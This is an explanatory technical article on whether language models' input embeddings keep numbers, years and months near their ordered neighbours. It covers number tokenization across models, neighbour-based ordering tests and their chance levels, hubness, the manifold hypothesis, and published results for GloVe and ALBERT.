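# Whether language models' input embeddings keep numbers and other ordered concepts next to their neighbours

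## Input embeddings and what it means to preserve order

Before its first layer, a language model replaces each piece of text, called a token, with a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. This vector is the token's input embedding. A token has the same input embedding whatever text surrounds it.

Many tokens stand for things that come in an order, such as 16, 17 and 18, or February, March and April. Each token has a separate vector, and the vectors normally start out random. If the vector for 17 ends up close to those for 16 and 18, this is a result of training, since nothing in the model's design forces it.

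### From text to vectors

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) defines this task as mapping a sequence of symbols (bytes or characters) to a sequence of entries from a finite vocabulary. An algorithm usually builds that vocabulary from a sample of text, so that frequent strings become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs". One tokenizer may have a token for the whole word, so that a single vector represents both the animal and the plural, while another produces "dog" and "s", which the model must then combine.

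Each token in the vocabulary has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up one row of a table called the embedding matrix. With V tokens in the vocabulary and d components in each vector, the matrix has V rows and d columns, and the token with ID i enters the model as row i. The model uses the ID only for this lookup, so even if a tokenizer gave the tokens for 16, 17 and 18 consecutive IDs, the model would get no information about their order from them.

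These tables are large. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024, *Aligned at the Start*). In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small Transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with the Llama 3 tokenizer and 1,024 components per vector. The embedding table holds about 131 million of the model's 320 million learned numbers.

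Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), which are older than these models, also give each word one fixed vector, and much of what people believe about the geometry of word meaning comes from them. Researchers train those vectors separately and then use them in some other program. An input embedding is a parameter of the language model itself. Training adjusts it together with all the later layers, and it has to be useful only to them. Khatir and colleagues call word2vec and GloVe vectors "static" embeddings and input embeddings "base" embeddings. Because the two kinds are trained differently, a finding about GloVe is only a reason to check for the same thing in input embeddings.

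Input embeddings also differ from contextual representations, which are the vectors the model's layers compute from them. In "May 17" and "room 17", the token 17 starts as the same row of the embedding table. After one layer, its two vectors differ because the layer has mixed in information from the preceding words. This distinction matters for ambiguous words. "May" has a single row for the month, the surname and the first word of a request, so the model can distinguish these uses only in its layers. A model could also have no order in its input embeddings and still develop some in later layers.

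Like the input embedding table, a model's output matrix has one row per token. It turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token that might come next. Some models use one matrix for both jobs, which is called weight tying. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, examined the matrices in 291 public repositories of open-weight models and found that 101 had tied matrices and 190 had separate ones.

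Tying matters for order because it changes which training updates a row receives. In an untied model, the prediction error changes a token's input row only when the token occurs in the text, but it changes the token's output row at every step, because the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A tied row receives both kinds of update. So in a tied model, 16 and 17 may end up close because they have similar effects as input, because the model has to predict them in similar places, or both, and the vectors alone do not show which. The small models of Fu and colleagues are tied.

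### Which numbers have a vector

Asking whether 17 lies near 18 presupposes that 17 and 18 have vectors. In Llama 3 they do: its tokenizer gives one token to each integer from 0 to 999, as Fu and colleagues note. Longer numbers come apart. GPT-4's tokenizer, for instance, follows a rule that cuts a run of digits into groups of three from the left, so that 1337 becomes 133 and 7. (A rule that counts from the right would give 1 and 337, which respects place value; Meister tests tokenizers of both sorts.)

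Grouping digits from the left complicates any test of order, because the row for 133 stands for both the quantity 133 and the opening digits of 1337 or 133,700. Its neighbours therefore may not reflect the quantity alone. The grouping also splits a year such as 2021 into 202 and 1, so the year has no vector of its own. Vocabularies without this rule can include whole years. In ALBERT, a 2019 model, Khatir and colleagues found a cluster of 203 tokens for years between 1816 and 2021.

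A splitting rule that allows three-digit tokens does not guarantee them, because it only sets where the text must break. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary then determines which of the remaining strings become tokens. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the rule splits "username12345" into "username", "123" and "45", but the vocabulary has no entry for "123", so the final tokens are "username", "1", "23" and "45". None of the five tokenizers Meister trained with the UnigramLM algorithm learned any multi-digit tokens, whatever the splitting rule.

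Other developers deliberately split every number into digits, so their models have ten number vectors. The number 17 enters such a model as the row for 1 followed by the row for 7, and a single vector for seventeen can form only in later layers. The supplement to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each in Llama 3, but as one, two, two and three tokens respectively in Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

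Open models from 2025 and 2026 differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3 works mostly digit by digit, while Olmo 3 mainly groups digits in threes. Solar Open, a model for Korean and English, uses single digits. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says this improves arithmetic by keeping numbers from being broken into arbitrary pieces. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models instead have a token for every number of up to three digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach shortens sequences and requires less computation at inference, but creates a large vocabulary of numbers whose vectors the model has to learn one by one.

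Models in the same family can tokenize numbers differently. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Llama 2 among the models with single-digit tokens and Llama 3.1 among those with multi-digit tokens. The survey by Altıntaş and colleagues reports that Microsoft's Phi-3 splits numbers into digits, while *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that Phi-4 has one token for each number up to 999.

| Model | Integers from 0 to 999 with their own vector | Source |
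|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | Fu and colleagues |
| Mamba-2.8B | 877 | Fu and colleagues |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 999 | Fu and colleagues |
| Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | Fu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | 1,000 | *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* |
| Qwen3, Gemma 2 | 10 | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| Solar Open | 10 | *Solar Open Technical Report* |

Testing is harder when a model has vectors for only some integers. GPT-2 lacks a vector for 181 of the first thousand, so for some numbers the next integer has no vector, and a test has to skip those numbers or treat the next available number as the neighbour. For models with only ten number vectors, a test can check only whether digits lie near their neighbours, such as 3 near 2 and 4. Month names and other ordered words don't have these problems if each has its own token.

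### Distance and neighbours

Two measures of distance are in common use. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, $\lVert a-b\rVert$. Cosine distance compares directions and ignores length:

$$d_{\cos}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Euclidean and cosine distance can disagree about which vector is nearest. For example, if a = (1, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1), then c is nearer to a by Euclidean distance (1 against 2), but b is nearer by cosine distance (0 against about 0.29) because it points the same way as a.

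The two measures can rank neighbours differently because the vectors differ in length. In OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model whose training text is public, Liu and colleagues measured lengths from 0.11 to 0.60 for the tokens that occurred in a sample of that text. They also found 251 rows with almost no length, nearly all of them around 3 × 10⁻¹², and none of those tokens occurred in the sample. The cause is weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by a factor slightly below one at each training step. This shrinks a row without changing its direction. So if a token never occurs in training, its row in an untied model keeps its random initial direction, and its neighbours by cosine distance are due to chance. This should not affect common numbers and month names, but a test that covers every row of the table will include such tokens.

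The k nearest neighbours of a token are the k other tokens whose vectors are closest to its own. One has to specify which tokens are candidates, because among all 128,256 entries of the Llama 3 vocabulary, the nearest neighbour of 17 might be a word such as "seventeen", which would not count against the order of the numbers. Nearest neighbours are also not always mutual. For points at 0, 2 and 3 on a line, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 2, but the nearest neighbour of 2 is 3.

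### Four kinds of order

"The embeddings keep the order" can mean several things, and they come apart in quite small examples.

Embeddings preserve local order when items adjacent in a sequence are among each other's k nearest neighbours. With k = 2, for example, the vectors for 16 and 18 must be the two nearest to the vector for 17, which must in turn be among the two nearest to each of them. Local order doesn't constrain the distances between items further apart, so 16 could be closer to 900 than to 40. With k = 1, it cannot hold throughout a sequence of three or more items, because each inner item has two adjacent items and only one nearest neighbour is counted. The usual score for local order, the topological ordering score, is the share of items that are among the k nearest neighbours of both adjacent items.

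Global order is stricter than local order in requiring the whole sequence to lie in the right order along one line or curve, but looser in allowing uneven spacing between items. Suppose the vectors for small, medium, large and huge lie on a straight line at positions 1, 2, 4 and 8. Global order is perfect because the items are in the right order along the line. But local order fails at k = 2, because the two nearest neighbours of large are medium (at distance 2) and small (at distance 3), while huge is at distance 4.

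The problem there is the spacing. Metric order (even spacing) means that distances between vectors are proportional to differences in value, so the step from 10 to 20 is ten times the step from 10 to 11. An evenly spaced line has global order. It also has local order at k = 2, since the two closest points to any inner item are the ones on either side. Global order does not guarantee metric order, however. If a model placed numbers by their logarithms, 1, 10 and 100 would be in perfect global order, but the equal intervals between them would not match the differences in value.

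Some sequences are cyclic, such as the months, where December is followed by January. Vectors preserve cyclic order if they respect this link from last to first as well as the others. For example, if the twelve months are placed at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, adjacent months are about 0.52 apart and months two steps apart are exactly 1 apart. The two nearest neighbours of every month, including December and January, are therefore the months before and after it. Local order is perfect, but the circle has no first or last month. The order around it fits a financial year starting in April as well as a calendar year starting in January. Projecting the months onto a straight line doesn't recover the calendar order either. On the diameter through January and July, February lands on the same point as December, March on November, and so on to June and August, because the months move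 along the line in one direction for half the year and back again for the other half.

Real embeddings have far more than two dimensions, so it is easy to find a direction that puts a few items in order. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, twelve vectors in general position always have some direction along which they fall into calendar order, or any other order, even if the vectors are random. A linear probe, which is a linear model trained to predict a quantity such as a number's value from a vector, is therefore evidence of order only when it also works on items left out of its training. Neighbour lists avoid this problem because making them involves no fitting. The only choices are the distance measure, the candidates and k.

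The question is whether training gives language models' input embeddings local order. If it does for numbers, the vectors nearest to that of 17 should be those of 16 and 18, rather than those of tokens that resemble 17 in some other way, such as 27, which ends in the same digit. The same test applies to months, sizes and other ordered words, though these sets have far fewer items. Where local order holds, the remaining questions are whether the neighbourhoods join into a line or a ring, how closely the spacing follows the values, and what in the training text could have produced the order.

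## Testing order with nearest neighbours

The published tests for local order all compare distances between vectors, but the score for random vectors and the highest possible score vary widely between tests. With one natural setting, a perfectly ordered number line scores close to zero.

### One number against others

The earliest of these tests are older than today's language models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) traces the subject back to two papers from 2019, when researchers mostly studied GloVe and word2vec vectors. The tests in one of them, *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2019), work on any table with one vector per number, so they also suit input embeddings.

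Each test starts from a number x and the number closest to it in value, x⁺. The vectors pass if x lies closer to x⁺ than to some other number x⁻, and the tests differ only in the choice of x⁻:

- In the one-versus-all test (OVA), x⁻ is every other number in the set. For x = 3 and x⁺ = 4, the vector for 4 must be the nearest of all to the vector for 3.
- In the strict contrastive test (SC), x⁻ is the second closest number in value, so 3 must lie nearer to 4 than to 5.
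- In the broad contrastive test (BC), x⁻ is the furthest number in the set, so 3 must lie nearer to 4 than to, say, 1,000,000.

In *Learning Numeral Embedding*, Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020) used the same three tests and added the average rank. For each number x, they sorted all the other numbers by how close their vectors were to that of x, and recorded the rank of x⁺. The average is 1 if x⁺ always comes first.

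| Measure | Best possible | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| OVA | 100% | 0.04% with 2,260 numbers |
| SC | 100% | 50% |
| BC | 100% | 50% |
| Average rank | 1 | 1,171 with 2,342 numbers |

Naik and colleagues checked the first three chance levels with random vectors, which scored 0.04%, 49.82% and 49.34%. The fourth is 1,171, the middle place, because in a random order x⁺ is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 2,341.

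BC is almost useless as a test of local order. Suppose a model kept small numbers in one region and large ones in another, but scrambled the numbers within each region. It would pass BC nearly every time but SC only about half the time, the rate expected by chance.

OVA is much stricter, but integers cause a difficulty because 2 and 4 are equally close to 3. Naik and colleagues removed triples that compared these two, but their definition of OVA still compares 4 with 2. On an evenly spaced line, the two tie. If the line is compressed, so that the steps get smaller as the numbers grow, n + 1 is always a little nearer to n than n − 1 is. With consecutive integers, every number that has a successor then passes OVA if the tester takes n + 1 as the closest number, and fails if the tester takes n − 1.

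One of the baselines of Jiang and colleagues shows how far a perfect order can fall short of 100%. They wrote the number line into the vectors by hand: one component held the logarithm of the number (plus a constant), and all the other components were the same for every number. These vectors scored 100% on BC but only 83.9% on OVA and 78.2% on SC. Part of the reason may be that taking logarithms can change which number is closest. In a set that contains 100, 119 and 140 with nothing in between, 119 is closer in value to 100, but its logarithm is closer to that of 140. The misses were small, since the average rank was 1.17, about what it would be if x⁺ came second whenever it did not come first. (The SC score is odd. A number that passes OVA must also pass SC, so SC should never be the lower of the two. Perhaps ties counted differently in the two tests.)

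A few very bad placements can dominate the average rank. Jiang and colleagues proposed two ways of building a number's vector as a weighted average of vectors for a few hundred typical numbers, which they chose by clustering. The version that clustered with a self-organizing map scored 67.7% on OVA, with an average rank of 15.9. The version that used a Gaussian mixture scored 57.9% on OVA, but its average rank was 1.75. The first version put the right number first more often, but when it missed, it sometimes ranked the right number far down the list.

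Naik and colleagues also predicted each number's value from the values of its nearest neighbours, using 80% of the numbers as the reference set and testing on the other 20%. This measure is looser than all the others except BC. For example, if the neighbours of 17 were 12, 19 and 20, their average would be 17, even though 16 and 18 are not among them.

### The topological ordering score

The topological ordering score, which Khatir and colleagues proposed for input embeddings, uses the numbers on both sides. If top_k(a) stands for the k nearest neighbours of a, a number x passes when it is on the lists of both adjacent numbers:

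$$x \in \text{top}_k(x-1) \cap \text{top}_k(x+1)$$

The score is the share of the n numbers in a group that pass:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f_k(x_i)$$

where f_k(x) is 1 if x meets the condition and 0 otherwise.

The condition for 17 uses the lists of 16 and 18 but not 17's own list, which is used to test 16 and 18. So if every number passes, adjacent numbers are on each other's lists, as local order requires.

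To see how the score behaves, suppose the vectors for 1 to 8 lie on a straight line, in the right order but unevenly spaced.

| Number | Position | Three nearest neighbours, closest first | Smallest k at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2, 3, 4 | never (nothing before it) |
| 2 | 2 | 3, 1, 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3, 2, 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 6, 7, 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 7, 5, 8 | 1 |
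| 7 | 12 | 6, 8, 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 14 | 7, 6, 5 | never (nothing after it) |

The number 4 is second on 3's list and third on 5's list, so it passes only when k is at least 3. The score is 4/8 = 0.5 at k = 1 and k = 2, and 6/8 = 0.75 at k = 3. The numbers at the two ends can never pass, since each has only one adjacent number. Without them, the score at k = 3 is 6/6 = 1.

The wide gap between 4 and 5 causes the failures at k = 2. The two numbers are 4 units apart, but 4 is 3 units from 2, and 5 is 3 units from 7. An ordered line passes at k = 2 as long as every gap is narrower than the next two gaps combined, on each side.

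### The highest possible score and the chance level

The limits in this part follow from the definition by counting. They are not results of Khatir and colleagues.

At k = 1, each number has one nearest neighbour. A number x passes only if it is the nearest neighbour of both x − 1 and x + 1, so each pass uses two of the n nearest-neighbour places, and at most n/2 numbers can pass. The line in the table reaches this limit, with four passes out of eight. Leaving out the two ends raises the limit slightly, to 50 out of 98 for the numbers from 1 to 100. Four of the six scores that Khatir and colleagues list under "k-1" are above one half, so they cannot all come from the published condition with k = 1.

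A compressed line scores far below one half, even though its order is perfect. Suppose each number n from 1 to 100 is at position log n. The distance from n up to n + 1 is log((n + 1)/n), which is always smaller than the distance down to n − 1, log(n/(n − 1)). So the nearest neighbour of every number is the next one up, except for 100, whose nearest neighbour is 99. To pass, a number x must be the nearest neighbour of x + 1, and this happens only when x + 1 is 100. So 99 is the only one of the 98 numbers that passes.

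At k = 2 the same line passes completely. The second nearest neighbour of n is n − 1, provided that n − 1 is closer than n + 2:

$$\frac{n}{n-1} < \frac{n+2}{n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n^2 < n^2 + n - 2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > 2$$

For n = 2, 1 and 4 tie, but this affects only the number 1, which is an end and cannot pass anyway. All 98 inner numbers pass. The smallest useful setting is therefore k = 2, the lowest k at which a perfect line can score 1, excluding the ends. Because even a perfect line cannot do so at k = 1, a low score there is almost no evidence about order.

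The chance level depends on k and on the size of the group. If the neighbour lists were random, x would be on the list of x − 1 with probability k/(n − 1), and likewise for x + 1. The chance of both is about

$$\left(\frac{k}{n-1}\right)^2$$

With n = 100 and k = 5, this is (5/99)², or about 0.26%, so even a score of 0.1, or 10 numbers out of 100, would be far above chance. For the same k, the chance rate is higher in smaller groups.

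| Group | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 items, such as weekdays | 11% | 25% | 69% |
| 12 items, such as months | 3.3% | 7.4% | 21% |
| 100 numbers | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.26% |

The formula is approximate, especially for small groups, because real neighbour lists depend on each other. But it is accurate enough to show that k = 5 is a poor choice for the days of the week.

### Hubs

The formula also assumes that every token is equally likely to appear on a neighbour list, which is often false in high-dimensional spaces. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009) studied how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points, a count they call its k-occurrence. As the number of dimensions rises, these counts become very uneven, and a few points, known as hubs, appear on very many lists. They concluded that this is an inherent property of high-dimensional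 space. Their longer paper, *Hubs in Space* (2010), calls the effect hubness.

Hubs can lower the topological ordering score by crowding other tokens off the nearest-neighbour lists, because a token must be on at least two lists to pass. Suppose n = 100 and k = 5, so the lists have 500 places in total, and ten hubs appear on 45 lists each. That leaves 50 places for the other 90 tokens. At most 25 of them can appear twice, so no more than 35 of the 100 tokens can pass, even if the embeddings are otherwise well ordered.

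Hubs also raise the chance level. A token on N lists passes under a random labelling with probability

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

because both of its adjacent numbers must happen to be among the N tokens that list it. For a hub with N = 45 this is about 20%. The expected score of the whole group is then about 2%, eight times the 0.26% from the simpler formula. So hubs lower the score that a well-ordered group can reach and raise the score of a random one. Counting the k-occurrences of the tokens shows quickly whether this is a problem in a given group.

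Some hubs are harmless. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen and Macocco (2025) studied next-token prediction, in which a language model compares a contextual representation with each row of the output matrix. They found many hubs, but these were frequent tokens to which the models constantly give a high probability, and removing them would serve no purpose. A test of local order instead measures an ordinary distance between two rows of the input table. Nielsen and Macocco say that hubs commonly arise with such distances and often spoil an analysis.

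### Missing numbers, candidates and groups

Three further choices can change the score without any change in the vectors.

Different ways of handling numbers that have no token can give very different scores. One of Khatir and colleagues' groups covers the numbers from 100 to 262 but contains only 115 of the 163 integers in that range. If the 48 missing integers were randomly distributed, only about half of the members would have both adjacent integers in the group. Counting members without both as failures would limit the score to about 0.5, while treating the next available number as adjacent would leave the maximum near 1. Khatir and colleagues do not state their rule, but they report a score of 1.0 for this group at k = 5, so they cannot have counted every member with a missing neighbour as a failure.

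They also don't specify whether a number's neighbours come from its own group or from the whole vocabulary. If they come from the whole vocabulary, a model could place the numbers on a perfect line and still fail at k = 2, because spelled-out numbers or prices could lie closer to each number than its adjacent numbers do. If they come only from the group, the test measures the order of the numbers among themselves, which is usually what one wants to know, but not whether the numbers lie closer to each other than to other tokens. The chance level for k = 5 also falls from 0.26% in a group of 100 to about 3 in 100 million in ALBERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens.

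The choice of group can bias the result. Khatir and colleagues used an algorithm to find their groups of numbers instead of choosing them in advance. They linked every token in the vocabulary to its k nearest neighbours by cosine distance, with stronger links for closer pairs. They then ran the Louvain method, which divides a network into communities with more internal links than expected by chance. They repeated this inside each community with a smaller k, going from 100 down to 6. In ALBERT, the first round produced 8 communities and the round with k = 6 produced 8,626.

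This is a reasonable way to discover that numbers form their own groups. It is less suitable for choosing which numbers to test for order, because both steps use the same neighbours. If the vector for 747 lay among words for aircraft, far from 746 and 748, the algorithm would put it in the aircraft community, and it would drop out of the score when it should count as a failure. This selection raises scores by an amount that is hard to guess, though it doesn't create order by itself, since the numbers within a community could still be thoroughly mixed. A tester can avoid this by fixing the set beforehand, for example as all integers from 0 to 999 that have a token.

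### Shuffling the labels

A good control keeps everything about the test the same except the link between vectors and numbers. The procedure is short:

1. Compute the score with the real labels.
2. Keep the vectors, the candidates, k and the rule for missing numbers, but deal out the group's numbers to its vectors at random.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat with new shuffles, say 1,000 times.
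4. Compare the real score with the shuffled ones.

The average shuffled score is the chance level for that group. It includes the effects of hubs and small group size, so no formula is needed. If none of 1,000 shuffles reaches the real score, the probability of scoring that high without any order is below about one in a thousand. Shuffling does not correct for the selection of numbers described above, because numbers that dropped out of the group are also missing from the shuffles.

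Coarse order is enough to beat a full shuffle, however. For example, 100 numbers could form ten well-separated clusters, one for each set of ten (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on), with no order inside a cluster. At k = 5, a number such as 14 has both adjacent numbers in its own cluster and is on each of their lists with probability 5/9, so it passes about 31% of the time. Numbers that begin or end a set of ten always fail, because one adjacent number is in another cluster. The overall score is about 0.25, nearly a hundred times the chance level, even though 14 is on average no closer to 15 than to 18.

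A test for fine order can shuffle numbers only within each set of ten, so that 14 may swap with 18 but not with 54. Every shuffle then keeps the coarse arrangement, and only order inside the sets can raise the real score above the shuffled ones. Lowering k also helps, as the same clusters score about 0.04 at k = 2.

Running the test on vectors with a known order, such as the handmade number line of Jiang and colleagues, can also help check the test's setting. If a perfect line scores 0.01, as the compressed one does at k = 1, the low score is caused by the setting.

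### Whether the vectors must lie on a smooth surface

Khatir and colleagues define local order for points on a manifold. A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space when one zooms in on any point, with the same number of dimensions everywhere. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a ball is a two-dimensional one. A figure of eight is not a manifold, because its crossing looks like an X however far one zooms in.

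Input embeddings may not have such a shape. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token and tracking how the count grows with r. On a smooth d-dimensional surface with points spread fairly evenly, the count grows roughly as r^d, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. If the slope changes significantly at some radius, the tokens around the given token are not arranged as they would be on a manifold of low curvature.

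They also tested a looser hypothesis, which they call a fibre bundle. For example, a long, narrow strip of paper is two-dimensional up close, but at distances much greater than its width, the count grows as it would on a line because only the length matters. In a fibre bundle, the slope can therefore fall as r increases, but it cannot rise. A significant rise is evidence against both hypotheses.

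Robinson and colleagues ran the tests on every token of four open models, with a significance level of 10⁻³.

| Model | Tokens | Reject the manifold | Reject the fibre bundle | Median dimension, small and large radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 and 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 and 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 and 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 and 5 |

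Only about one token in a thousand gives a rejection. Without a correction for the number of tests, a threshold of 10⁻³ would produce about that many by chance, roughly 50 in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest are below one in a million. In principle, one genuine exception is enough to rule out a manifold, since a manifold has to be smooth everywhere. They also point to the estimated dimensions, which vary greatly from token to token. In Pythia, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 2 to 235.

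There is a way out for the manifold, which they acknowledge. The tests are valid only up to a certain radius, which depends on how sharply the surface bends, and they estimated that radius by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. If the true radius is smaller, the vectors could lie on a manifold after all, but a very crumpled one. (One can always draw a smooth curve through a finite set of points if it may bend as much as it likes, so the hypothesis has content only together with a limit on the bending.)

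Most of the tokens that gave rejections are words and word fragments. In Pythia, three of the 54 are numbers: 1990, 198 and 120. Robinson and colleagues suspect that tokens with several meanings cause some of the irregularities. This could explain 198, which can be a quantity or the first three digits of a year in the 1980s, but they did not test the explanation for numbers.

A neighbour test is still valid, because it does not need a manifold. Finding the k nearest neighbours of 17 requires only the distance from 17 to each candidate. The neighbour lists are equally well defined whether the vectors form a smooth curve, a branching tree or a loose cloud. For example, three lines of points that meet at one point, like the letter Y, do not form a manifold. The points along each arm still have the right neighbours, and at k = 2 only the points around the junction can fail. Khatir and colleagues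 also worked without the surface, since they measured cosine distance between the vectors themselves.

Smoothness would matter for stronger claims, such as those about positions along a number line or the distance from 10 to 20 measured along it, because they require showing that there is a line. Khatir and colleagues describe their strictest setting as one where x + 1 lies "exactly between" x and x + 2, but a neighbour list cannot establish this. If x and x + 2 are 1.2 apart and x + 1 is at a distance of 1 from each, x + 1 can be the nearest neighbour of both without lying geometrically between them.

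## What neighbour tests have found for numbers

In the word vectors of the 2010s, a number's neighbours were usually similar to it in size, but they were seldom the numbers just before and after it. In the language model ALBERT, most numbers up to 100 and nearly all years do lie close to the adjacent numbers. Most of the evidence on newer models is indirect.

### Older word vectors

Naik and colleagues ran their three tests on GloVe, skip-gram vectors (the word2vec method) and FastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of its spelling. They used 2,260 numbers that had a vector in every model. Jiang and colleagues trained their own skip-gram vectors on Wikipedia and tested the 2,342 most frequent numbers.

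| Vectors | OVA | SC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 6 billion tokens of text | 18.4% | 62.9% | 84.0% |
| GloVe, 840 billion tokens | 11.1% | 55.4% | 88.5% |
| FastText, Wikipedia | 13.9% | 60.0% | 96.2% |
| Skip-gram, window of 5 words | 8.9% | 55.4% | 96.4% |
| Skip-gram of Jiang and colleagues | 12.2% | 51.0% | 96.0% |

The BC scores are high, so these vectors separate small numbers from very large ones. On SC, where chance is 50%, every model scored below 63%. OVA scores are far above the chance level of 0.04%, but even in the best model, more than 80% of numbers were closer to some other number than to the correct neighbour.

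When an embedding failed these tests, the numbers it placed nearest were often still of roughly the right size. Naik and colleagues predicted a number's value from its nearest neighbours, and the largest GloVe model reached an R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, although it passed OVA only 11% of the time. In the skip-gram vectors of Jiang and colleagues, the right number ranked 144th on average out of 2,341, well within the top tenth.

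Any fine order in the vectors may have been limited to common numbers. Naik and colleagues also trained all three kinds of vector from scratch and tested them on 31,860 numbers, most of which must be much rarer. OVA scores were at most 0.09%, and SC scores were between 49% and 51%, which is chance level. BC scores were still between 73% and 98%. Rarity may not fully explain these results, because training only on sentences that contain numbers made no significant difference.

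For language models all of this is history, and the results give only a baseline for what simpler training on text produces.

### How the number groups in ALBERT were found

In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir and colleagues got their number groups by automatically dividing ALBERT's whole vocabulary. They chose ALBERT, according to an earlier version, *Concept Formation and Alignment in Language Models* (Khatir and Reddy, 2024), because it had the fewest components per vector of the three models they examined at that stage (the others were GloVe and Google's T5), and they expected a compact space to show clearer structure. The main results therefore come from the model they expected to show the clearest structure.

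The links between neighbouring tokens, on which the division rests, have weights. The formula for them comes from UMAP, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions:

$$w(i,j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d(i,j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here d is cosine distance, and ρ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The scale σ is chosen separately for each token so that the token's weights add up to log₂ k.

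Suppose k = 4 and the four nearest neighbours of 17 are at distances 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. The weights, which must add up to 2, are 1, 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11. Doubling all four distances would leave the weights unchanged. This is useful for numbers because a widely spaced stretch of them is linked as strongly as a densely packed one.

The Louvain method then looks for the division into groups that maximizes a quantity called modularity:

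$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{s_i s_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

A is the weight of the link between i and j, s is the total weight of a token's links, and m is the total weight in the network. The last factor is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The fraction inside the brackets is the expected weight between i and j if the links were random, so Q is high when the links inside groups are heavier than expected by chance. The algorithm starts with every token in its own group and keeps moving tokens into a neighbour's group as long as Q rises. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats these steps.

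Khatir and Reddy allowed only one or two of these merging rounds. Merging adds up the link weights, which favours further merging of small groups, and after a few rounds the weights no longer reflect distances between vectors. They therefore built a new network for each finer level.

This procedure doesn't use the values of the numbers, but it produced groups that cover ranges, such as 0 to 100, 100 to 262, 300 to 400, and the years from 1816 to 2021. If the last digit had dominated the distances, the groups would have been sets such as 7, 17, 27 and 37. So size seems to affect the distances between ALBERT's input embeddings more than the last digit does, at least at this scale.

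### The ordering scores

The first three rows below are topological ordering scores from Khatir and colleagues, apparently for ALBERT only. The last two rows, calculated for comparison, give the expected score if the numbers formed separate clusters of ten (300 to 309, 310 to 319 and so on) with no order inside a cluster.

| Group | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, 1816–2021 (203 tokens) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
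| 0–100 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 300–400 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Unordered tens, number on both adjacent lists | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Unordered tens, number on either adjacent list | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Khatir and colleagues give no scores for shuffled labels, but the published definition requires a number to be on the lists of both adjacent numbers, and chance alone would give well under 1% at k = 3 or k = 5 in groups of this size. Separate clusters with no internal order could score higher, but at most 0.5 for k = 3, using sets of four, and 0.67 for k = 5, using sets of six. Even the group from 300 to 400 is above both limits, so its vectors would have to be ordered at the scale of a few numbers.

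A separate worry is that the groups were chosen by the same neighbour links, but for the years we can limit how much this matters. The range from 1816 to 2021 has 206 years, and only three are missing from the group. A score of 0.98 means that about 199 of the 203 passed. If all three missing years had failed and had also caused the years on either side to fail, the score would still be about 0.94. The bound is much weaker for the numbers from 100 to 262, since 48 of the 163 are missing.

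### The scores at k = 1

For k = 1, the years score 0.86 and the numbers from 0 to 100 score 0.68, although the published definition limits the score to about 0.5. The program that computed these scores must have differed from that definition.

One possibility is that the list of neighbours was one item too long. Software for finding nearest neighbours often returns the token itself as the first result, so programmers ask for k + 1 results and discard one. If the token had already been removed, "k = 1" would mean two neighbours, and a perfect line could score 1. This slip would be harmless, because unordered tens would still score only 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36 in the three columns, far below the reported figures.

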